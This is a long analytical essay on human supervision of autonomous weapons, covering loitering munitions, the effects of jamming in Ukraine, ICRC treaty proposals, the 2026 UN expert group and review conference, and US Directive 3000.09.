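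Ukraine and Russia both plainly want autonomy so that they need fewer people to operate their weapons. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a report from a Ukrainian news agency, describes autonomy as a way for Ukraine's smaller army to reduce the number of decisions each operator makes, and perhaps to let one person run many systems. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, relays a Russian arms-industry source's claim that new AI already lets an operator control several small attack drones at once and switch between them. That claim came through Russia's state news agency and may be advertising.

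An "abort all" button would save the second lorry by stopping both munitions within 11 seconds, but it would also spare any real launcher that one of them had found. The developer could also make each munition circle for 10 seconds after a match before it dives. That would extend the window to 22 seconds, enough for both aborts, though a launcher might drive off in the meantime.

Cowen and Williams would instead change the default from a veto ("management by exception") to an approval ("management by consent"), except when there is almost no time to decide. They prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged. If the operator answered slowly, the weapon would then not attack the second lorry. A gun defending a ship can't wait for an answer, but a loitering munition can usually go round again, so its 12-second window is largely a design choice.

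### When the link fails

The calculations so far assume a working link. If the enemy jams it, the operator can neither see the lorry nor send the abort, and the munition follows whatever rule its developer and commander gave it for that case. If that rule is to keep searching, the operator goes from being on the loop to being out of the loop mid-mission.

Jamming is routine in Ukraine, and forces there have responded by giving drones more autonomy. The most common form is "target lock". El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes it, drawing on a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator finds a target on the video feed, selects it and marks it for the guidance software. The software then keeps the target in view and steers the drone towards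 it. If jamming cuts the video or the command link in the last seconds of the approach, the drone still completes the attack.

A drone's own movements can also break its link to the operator. The Hornet, a Ukrainian drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and Zhluktenko says that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres can make the antenna lose its satellite. A veto is most valuable in the final seconds of an attack, so a force that counts on aborting during the dive would need to test the link under those conditions.

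AI guidance seems to offer a real military benefit. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quotes a Ukrainian pilot who struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have reached it without the extra guidance. This is one pilot's account of a single strike, but it fits the general pattern that Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article for a Norwegian engineering magazine. People still fly the drones manually to the target area, and neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight. Longer-range drones can operate without a pilot and still strike a target that a person chose. In Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026), a soldier uses a laptop to programme each drone with its target before launch.

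If the link fails after a munition has locked on to a target, the operator can no longer reconsider the strike, for example when a civilian car pulls up beside the target. But a person has still looked at that particular object and chosen it. When a munition searches for its own target, the person has chosen only a type of object and an area to search. If the link fails before the munition finds anything, nobody will look at the object before the strike. The American directive uses the same distinction to separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons.

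Ukrainian sources describe some drones that seem to search for targets themselves. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says that an operator can guide a drone to the target area and that, if contact is lost, the drone then searches for and identifies the target independently. He thinks it is too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons and warns that on a 200-kilometre flight an error could turn the drone against friendly forces or civilians. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) quotes soldiers of the Khartiia brigade as saying that the Bumblebee drone picks out a specific target from a stored database and can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Zhluktenko told Business Insider that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. His statement is hard to reconcile with a drone that selects its own target without a pilot,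 unless a person has confirmed the target first.

The best-documented search attack is a Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The small drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of the building next to it and killed three civilians. Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station. Ukrainian officers and drone experts concluded that its software then chose the exact target by itself, probably propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* gives a fuller account in Polish.

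The investigators found no antennas for remote control on the drones, but a drone without antennas might simply follow a programmed route. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted module containing terrain photographs and code, which the experts read as instructions to recognise and attack particular objects. Reporters also saw commercial Nvidia computers inside two similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. All of this analysis comes from the Ukrainian side, and Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold. If they do, the Russian operators had no link through which they could guide, observe or terminate anything after launch.

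Some cases fall between lock and search. Suppose the operator marks a launcher, jamming cuts the link, and the launcher drives behind a row of trees. Two vehicles come out. The software has to identify the marked one, and if it picks the wrong one, it has in effect chosen a new target. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which by Ukraine's count hit 41 Russian aircraft at their bases in June 2025, may be another such case. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. It is unclear from this account whether a person had selected each aircraft beforehand. Either way, a harmful mistake is much less likely with parked bombers on a military airfield than with vehicles on a public road.

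### Limits that work without an operator

If a munition may lose its communications link, its commander has to rely on restrictions that still apply without supervision. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort control measures into three groups. The first covers the weapon's own settings, such as where, for how long and against what it may operate. The second covers the surroundings, for example using the weapon only where there are no civilians or keeping them out during the operation. The third covers human supervision and intervention, and is the only group that stops working when the link is lost. They conclude that forces need a combination of all three.

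The table shows how the settings would apply to the munition searching for launchers.

| Limit | Who sets it, and when | What the munition needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Commander, before launch; operator enters the coordinates | A reliable measure of its own position | Jammed navigation puts it outside the square |
| Duration | Commander, before launch, within the endurance the developer built in | A clock | Civilians arrive before the two hours are up |
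| Target type | Developer or unit specialists write the profile, perhaps years earlier; commander chooses it before launch | Sensors and matching software | A load of pipes fits the profile |
| Self-deactivation | Developer builds the mechanism; commander sets the conditions for it before launch | A way to detect that a condition has arisen | The mechanism fails, or the munition falls on somebody |

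The time limit is the most reliable of these because the enemy cannot easily interfere with it. The area limit is weaker because it depends on navigation, which Russia and Ukraine both jam. Some drones navigate despite jamming by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. The Russian V2U, an earlier drone that selects its own targets, navigates this way, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This technique lets a drone attack without a link to its operator, but it can also keep the drone inside its boundary.

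Limits also protect civilians only if the person setting them intends it. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently restricted to one petrol station and to propane tanks as targets. Both limits may have worked as planned, and three people died because the planners had chosen a place full of civilians. The commander of the loitering munition might do more good by controlling the surroundings. Waiting until the road is empty removes most of the lorries that the software could mistake for launchers, so nobody has to veto an attack on them.

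If, as a safeguard, munitions deactivated on losing the link, a single jammer in the square could bring down every one sent there, which is why Ukrainian forces want drones that carry on. As a compromise, a commander could allow a munition to finish a dive if the operator had already seen the target and let the attack proceed, but not to start a new attack until the link returned. Two hours of jamming would then make the mission fail, but jamming in the last five seconds would make no difference. This rule keeps most of the benefit of target lock and prevents the munition from searching for targets unsupervised.

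### Whether spreading control leaves anyone in control

The people who set these limits act long before the operator has anything to watch, and Trabucco bases her wider argument on this. She treats human control as a series of judgements that designers, commanders and operators make over a weapon's life. She writes in Just Security that operators are the final safeguard but in some ways have the least control of the three.

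The time calculation supports her view. The operator contributes directly to only two of its six quantities, comprehension time and decision time. Developers determine the display delay and the abort time, and they largely determine comprehension time too, because they design what the screen shows. Their choice of training data also affects how often false alerts appear. The commander decides how many munitions one person supervises, and therefore how likely a second alert is. A developer who trains the software to tell pipes from rocket tubes prevents that mistake in every munition of the type, while an operator who aborts a dive prevents it only in that attack.

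An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, goes further and calls human approval at the moment of the strike the wrong solution. It argues that algorithms may by then have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human little real choice, and that approving every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. It proposes building human preferences into the software beforehand. Warships with Aegis, a system that can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, have used a similar approach for decades. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the commander selects "doctrines" that set how much Aegis does alone, depending on the kind of threat and the ship's location. The doctrines then apply the commander's judgement to engagements that the commander never considers individually.

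McFarland applies a similar idea to the law in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, suggesting that the legal demand for human intervention be treated as a form of risk management. On this view, the weapon's control system takes over part of the operator's role, and the responsible person has to make sure that the weapon works within the state's overall system of control. He points out that less intervention need not make a prohibited outcome more likely. That seems right for Phalanx firing at missiles over open sea.

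Critics of spreading control across many people worry that nobody will have enough of it. Annett and Giordano associate authority exercised mainly in design and authorisation with a "diffusion of responsibility" and, at higher levels of autonomy, with less clarity about who commands. GIGA, a German research institute, attributes the problem to a lack of knowledge. It says that programmers cannot predict how a learning algorithm will develop in use, commanders and operators don't understand how the system reaches its decisions, and manufacturers may be remote from the conditions of battle. The invented munition's software doesn't keep learning after delivery, so the point about programmers doesn't apply to it, but the other two apply fully.

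The munition could hit the lorry even though everyone did a defensible job. The developer tests the software against ordinary lorries, finds a low error rate, and expects the operator to catch the remaining errors. The commander reads the error rate, sets a modest area and duration, and also counts on the operator. The operator sees a red box marked "launcher" and assumes that the engineers and the commander have already dealt with lorries. Control is divided among the three, but nobody has asked whether builders in this square carry steel pipes, because each relied on someone else to prevent the mistake.

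Trabucco answers that states must specify who makes each judgement, and when and where. She also wants commanders to receive essential information about how a system fails under particular conditions. In the lorry example, this would close the gap if the developer had to report which civilian vehicles the software confuses with launchers, and the commander had to check the square for them before launch. The objection is strong against a military that says only that humans are involved throughout, but naming the person responsible for each check would make it much weaker.

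However carefully the work is divided, the people who act earlier can't know what will happen later. Trabucco concedes that no testing can predict every outcome and that commanders rarely know how an environment will change. If a family stops beside a real launcher 90 minutes into the search, the operator may be the only person able to see them. The operator has a 12-second window and 11 seconds of work to do, so they can save the family only if it comes into view almost as soon as the munition makes its match.

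## The case for requiring supervision and intervention after activation

The family beside the launcher survives only if somebody is watching, has a working abort command and has time to use it. The ICRC wants the law to require this supervision and ability to intervene wherever feasible. It has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021, and its position paper of October 2025, updated that December, sets out what the treaty should contain.

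### The rules the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants two kinds of autonomous weapon banned outright. One is unpredictable weapons, whose user cannot understand, predict and explain how they will function and what they will do. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". It expects this ban to cover weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, and some swarms.

The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. A soldier may surrender or be wounded between activation and strike. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would end up using them.

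The invented munition would probably escape both bans, since it hunts vehicles and its software does not change in flight. The ICRC would still restrict it in several ways at once:

- *Targets*: only objects that are military by nature, such as launchers.
- *Time and area*: a limited duration and a limited geographic scope.
- *Scale*: a limited number of engagements.
- *Situation*: use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
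- *Supervision*: a human user who can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and, where appropriate, deactivate it.

The ICRC's supervision rule applies "to the maximum extent feasible", a qualification that summaries of its position tend to omit. A weapon that nobody can supervise must instead have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. The ICRC therefore does not require a human on the loop for every autonomous weapon. Its rule on the situation of use may be harder to satisfy. If the 100 square kilometres contained a single inhabited farmhouse, using the weapon there would break that rule, so the commander would have to redraw the square or choose another weapon.

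### Why limits set beforehand may not be enough

The ICRC also holds that the commander must assess every possible strike at activation. This assessment does not remove the need for later supervision, because the commander can take account only of changes that are reasonably foreseeable, and some are not.

Suppose a lost aid convoy parks beside a launcher an hour into a munition's flight. The launcher is still a lawful target, and the munition's software computes the same match because the launcher's heat and shape have not changed. But an attack would now kill more civilians, and the number may be excessive. A target profile cannot capture this change because it describes only the launcher.

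If a developer added a rule forbidding attacks when the camera detects warm bodies within 50 metres, the munition would hardly ever attack, because launchers have crews. A useful rule would have to distinguish aid workers from soldiers and then weigh the aid workers' likely deaths against the military value of destroying this launcher today. Even the simpler question of whether something is a military objective requires, according to the ICRC, a value judgement in context that no formula can fully replace.

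The last step in the argument is that Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they may not lawfully strike the target or that a strike would do excessive harm to civilians. Nobody can do that without information about the target and a way to stop the weapon. The ICRC concludes that developers should build in both. It adds that if one available munition allows rapid intervention and another does not, the existing duty to take precautions may require the commander to use the first.

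The phrase "becomes apparent" is the weak point, because a commander with no video feed learns nothing about the convoy, and it is doubtful that the duty to cancel ever arises. Armies also lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can recall. The ICRC's case is strongest when the weapon stays active for a long time. A shell lands soon after somebody chose the target, while the munition may strike nearly two hours after any person last considered the square. If the munition searched one empty field for two minutes, the argument from changed circumstances would add little to the limits the commander had already set.

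### What forces already do

The ICRC observes that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, which is good evidence that the requirement is practical, at least for those weapons. Many of them are fixed in place, and most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. The crew of a gun like Phalanx is aboard the ship it protects and doesn't need a radio link across enemy territory to switch it off. The operator of the loitering munition does need one, so current practice is weaker evidence that the requirement is practical for that weapon.

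Mines are the major exception, and the ICRC cites them as a warning. In 1996 states agreed on fencing, monitoring and time limits to protect civilians from mines. The next year most of those states decided these measures were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned them.

However, states have accepted technical limits as a substitute for supervision of some weapons that find their targets within seconds. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions permits some weapons that scatter submunitions, on conditions that include having fewer than ten submunitions, each built to detect and engage a single object and to destroy or deactivate itself electronically. The convention doesn't require anyone to watch the submunitions after release.

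### Meaningful human control and the five levels

Supervision is meant to preserve what is usually called "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, introduced the phrase in 2013 while criticising British policy, and it caught on partly because it is hard to oppose. In 2016 Article 36 defined the phrase more fully, asking for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of intervening; and accountability. The United States has preferred the looser "appropriate levels" wording of its own directive.

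This leaves open how much control a particular weapon needs, a question the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini address in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They use the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, which runs from the most human control to the least. The last column applies the scale to the running example.

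| Level | Software's part | Human's part | The munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in choosing the target | Deliberates about the target and starts the attack | Operator finds a launcher on the video feed and aims at it |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | Operator picks one of four marked vehicles |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | The variant that waits for a click |
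| 4 | Selects a target | Has a limited time to veto | The munition as the commander launched it |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | None | The same munition after jamming cuts its link |

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of human control for all weapons. They propose that the stricter levels apply by default, because nobody can be certain how autonomous weapons will behave, and that states allow less control only for exceptions they have listed in an international agreement. Each exception must still let humans perform three roles: helping to prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, remaining legally answerable for the attack, and making the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because machines are not moral agents.

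A ship's missile defence is a good candidate for an exception at level four. An incoming missile could sink the ship while the crew waits for approval, the missile has nobody aboard, and there are few civilians on the open sea to hit by mistake. The crew can also intervene most usefully well before any veto, for example by taking the gun out of automatic mode until an airliner has passed overhead.

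The case for exempting the loitering munition from the default rule is much weaker. The munition kills the launcher's crew, may mistake a lorry for a launcher and, unlike the ship's gun, can usually delay its attack until an operator responds. Under the default rule, the commander could not use the munition in its current form at level four.

The scale is crude because level four includes both an operator with two minutes to veto and one with two seconds. Any agreed exception would therefore also need to pass the time calculation for that weapon. The scheme also depends on states first accepting the strict default, and the military powers have resisted weaker rules.

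### Letting humans return at chosen moments

An operator can supervise a munition without watching a screen for two hours. A designer can let the munition search alone and bring the operator back when a person is most likely to change the outcome. Annett and Giordano's escalation checkpoints apply the same idea to whole operations.

The commander might set three such moments for the munition. After 60 minutes, the operator and commander check whether the intelligence about the square is still good. Before the search moves within a kilometre of the village, the operator checks whether people have returned home. After any match, the munition circles while the operator looks at the object and approves or refuses the dive. If each check takes 30 seconds and a flight involves four checks, the operator spends two minutes of the two hours on that munition. The operator could supervise ten munitions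 with 20 minutes of work, provided the checks did not all come at once.

This arrangement would use human attention better than continuous watching. It would also need a working link only at certain times, and a munition that has lost contact could climb or fly back towards the operator before a scheduled check.

A munition can measure time well and its own position fairly well, so either can trigger the operator's return. It cannot reliably recognise that "something unusual has happened", because software that missed the significance of the aid convoy would also fail to alert the operator to it. The check after every match therefore matters most, since it doesn't depend on the software detecting its own errors. However, it also moves the munition from level four to level three and removes some of the speed and independence that made an autonomous weapon attractive.

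### Jammed links and nominal supervisors

Jamming is the most practical objection to a required link, since one jammer could disable every munition that may fly only under supervision.

The ICRC answers the military objection with its feasibility clause. Where supervision is impossible, the clause substitutes a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. This gives up much of the protection, because the munition would still serve its purpose for the rest of the two hours and could search for and attack targets unsupervised during that time. A state that expected jamming everywhere could also claim that supervision was never feasible.

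In 1907 states agreed to a stricter rule for unanchored naval mines, which must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A similar rule for the munition would require it to become harmless within a set time after the link fails, perhaps five minutes. During that time it could try to restore contact but could not start a new attack. Forces under heavy jamming would lose some munitions this way and would understandably object. The ICRC has not said how much military disadvantage makes supervision infeasible, and a treaty with the same wording would leave each state to decide.

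The other serious objection is that the operator may supervise in name only. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Even Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the expert group that this bias threatens meaningful human control. If operators nearly always agree with the software, requiring one will add very little protection, even though it provides a person to blame.

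Bad supervision may be worse than none. A commander who trusts the operator to catch mistakes may accept a square with a busy road through it, even though the same commander would have reason to choose an empty one knowing that nobody could stop the munition. The ICRC's proposal adds supervision to the other limits without relaxing any of them, but commanders may relax them anyway in practice.

How often supervisors catch errors is an empirical question. The objection that they miss errors is a good argument against a rule that merely requires a person at a console, but not against one that requires *effective* supervision. A force could satisfy the stricter rule only by giving the operator enough time, a usable picture of the situation and few enough weapons to watch.

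### What the UN expert group adopted in September 2026

Delegations at the UN talks have disagreed for years about how to word such requirements. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 draft would have banned the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegations argued over the meaning of that phrase at the September 2025 session.

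The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing humanitarian law to its section on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move matters because a state can more easily say that it already complies if human control is merely part of existing law. Meanwhile, "meaningful" had dropped out of the drafts' central phrase, and the final session's programme, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), listed a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

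The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The final definition still depends on what a system can do, so a state could not avoid the rules on supervision by adding an abort command. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), another article by Sari, published in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition.

The adopted elements require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. In den Bosch presented them a week later at a preparatory meeting. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the elements also specify how people exercise this control and set out measures to support it, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

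Changes made in the final week weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some of these cuts directly affect the operator. Only a developer can equip the munition with an abort command or a display showing how good a match is, and an operator who cannot predict what the munition normally does will struggle to notice when it malfunctions. In August the ICRC had asked states to keep the requirements of predictability and explainability, which it linked to the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

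The ICRC had also asked the group to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to restore a limit that was in the December 2025 draft but not the July one. That limit allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. In November the ICRC was still asking states for the ban on targeting people.

Türkiye joined the consensus but put its own interpretation on record. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that paragraph 36(d), one of the provisions on control, does not rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised.

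It is reasonable not to require constant control, and even the ICRC doesn't ask for it. But the point about authorised parameters could justify much less supervision. If it also covers searching for and attacking launchers, the commander's square and two-hour limit would be enough, and the video link would be optional. Türkiye's two examples don't make clear whether it does, and its statement doesn't bind anyone else.

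Sari identifies another difficulty in deciding where an operator would intervene. The definition covers any "combination" of weapons and components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a possible target, another may confirm it and a third machine may attack it, and these roles can change during the mission. If something went wrong elsewhere in the network, an operator watching the munition's camera would see only the last part of the process.

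### The review conference of November 2026

The report left the next step to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on Saturday 21 November. Support for a treaty had grown quickly, although the available counts measure slightly different commitments. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number backing a binding instrument at 98.

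Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol is the CCW's usual form for binding rules on one kind of weapon. On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

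The conference gave the expert group until 2028 to develop an instrument but did not commit to a protocol. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, so the result could be a binding protocol or a document without legal force. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the treaty proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal.

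In September, Russia had accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but it wanted each state to choose the forms and methods and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Britain and China were more guarded and asked for a mandate that could win broad or mutual agreement.

Austria had wanted much more. In September its delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing. After the conference the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said states could still reach a binding instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to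 conclude one by the end of 2026.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate it outside the 1980 convention, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. But Russia has already called discussion outside the convention counterproductive, and a treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would leave some of the most important developers of these weapons free to decide how closely an operator must watch.

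## The case that the decisive human judgement comes before activation

Many American officers, lawyers and officials think the most important human judgement is made when a commander authorises a weapon for a known purpose, place and time. They see the weapon as then carrying out that decision, like a missile that nobody can call back after launch, and they treat the operator's supervision as secondary.

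### Judgement before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, made an early version of this argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a reply to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They wrote that such a weapon is "never entirely human-free", because somebody has to program its parameters and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular battlespace. They expected that American forces would, for practical reasons, stop keeping a human in the loop. A single Predator drone needed at least 55 people to run it by some estimates, an enemy could jam its link to the operator, and human operators might be too slow for future combat. The war in Ukraine has since borne out their concern about jamming.

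Their definition of a semi-autonomous weapon gives the earlier decision a lot of weight, because it includes weapons that engage "categories of targets" that a human operator selects. Under this definition, the invented munition might be only semi-autonomous, since people chose the category "rocket launchers" before launch. Under the UN group's 2026 text, the same munition would be autonomous.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 for its 2023 edition. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he takes appropriate human judgement to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. He imagines a future air-to-air missile used where radio links don't work, so nobody can overrule it after launch. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its software then looks for a target. Horowitz counts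 the authorisation and the launch as two human judgements, and he sees a smarter seeker as the missile's only difference from today's AMRAAM.

The difference may be larger than that, because a pilot who uses the AMRAAM in the ordinary way has already picked out a particular aircraft, whereas the operator of Horowitz's missile may have chosen only a kind of aircraft and a region of sky. The comparison works best when the region is small and the flight is short, because then there are few aircraft the missile could hit.

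Horowitz also considers harder cases. He would hold a commander accountable for sending out an uncrewed fighter that hunts enemy bombers by itself. He expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission, because it could meet many kinds of object. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomous weapons without weakening accountability. The loitering munition falls between the fighter and the tank, because its target is distinctive but it searches over roads that lorries use.

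Brennan Deveraux, a researcher at the US Army War College, takes the argument furthest. He argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) that people are "always in control" of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activation, and quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, as saying that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

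If people are always in control, though, no use of the weapon could fail a test of human control. A commander who launched the munition over a crowded town without reading the intelligence would still have chosen the mission, the time and the place. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) recounts how Russian operators sent a drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and they too had made those choices. Horowitz's version is easier to defend because it requires an *informed* decision, which a commander can fail to make. Deveraux's practical proposals also depend less on his slogan than on making commanders prepare properly.

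### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule requires a weapon's designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not specify what level is appropriate, so the level can vary with the weapon and the mission. Horowitz points out that the directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop" and says the omission was intentional. A human in the loop has to approve each engagement, but a person can exercise judgement over the use of force an hour earlier. A sailor who switches Phalanx to automatic mode has judged that the ship needs it, but approves none of the shots that follow.

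The directive also requires developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

This last condition is the closest the directive comes to a rule about control after activation. If a fault carries the munition towards the edge of the square, it has to break off or request input from the operator, and if jamming blocks the request, it has to break off. But if the munition is well inside the square, with an hour left, and is diving at the lorry loaded with pipes, its software detects nothing wrong, so it neither breaks off nor requests input. The condition protects against departures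 from the commander's intent that the machine can measure, such as being in the wrong position or exceeding the time limit.

Some autonomous weapons also need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Horowitz says that non-lethal systems and weapons defending ships and bases are exempt. The loitering munition would need both reviews. According to the Pentagon's summary, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

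One stated purpose of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A commander can't personally test whether the software confuses pipes with rocket tubes, so the more a force relies on judgement before launch, the more it relies on tests and reviews that outsiders can hardly check. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

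In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that helps to teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

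The survey suggests that a written safeguard may not reach the people building a system, which is a problem for a commander who assumes that somebody else has already checked the system. It does not show that any weapon escaped the directive's reviews, because the principles come from a separate 2021 memo, the ten projects included surveillance and planning tools, and some projects were at an early stage.

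### The order to revise the directive

The 2023 version of the directive may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how a revised directive would prevent attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He credited the existing version with ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate within geographic limits, allow for termination and resist enemy manipulation. He worried that a rushed update might shorten testing or make commanders and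 operators less able to exercise judgement.

The memorandum also requires security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement is in tension with the case for judgement before launch, because a munition that nobody can reach after launch does not obviously meet it. The Pentagon could answer that corrective action includes changing the software between missions, but the memorandum does not specify whether it does.

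Outside the Pentagon, people disagree about how much to change its definitions of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for definitions that cover the whole AI-enabled kill chain, including software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets. A definition that broad would matter for the commander's judgement as well as for the weapon. If software had identified the 10 km square as the most likely place to find launchers, the commander's decision to search it would rest on a machine's interpretation, so moving the human decision earlier would not solve the problem of relying on a machine.

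Congress might also write part of the policy into law. A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require human judgement and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing. The bill does not define human judgement.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures its forces use to decide what to strike, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June.

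A new chapter of the doctrine describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. Its drafters saw a need for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but did not write any.

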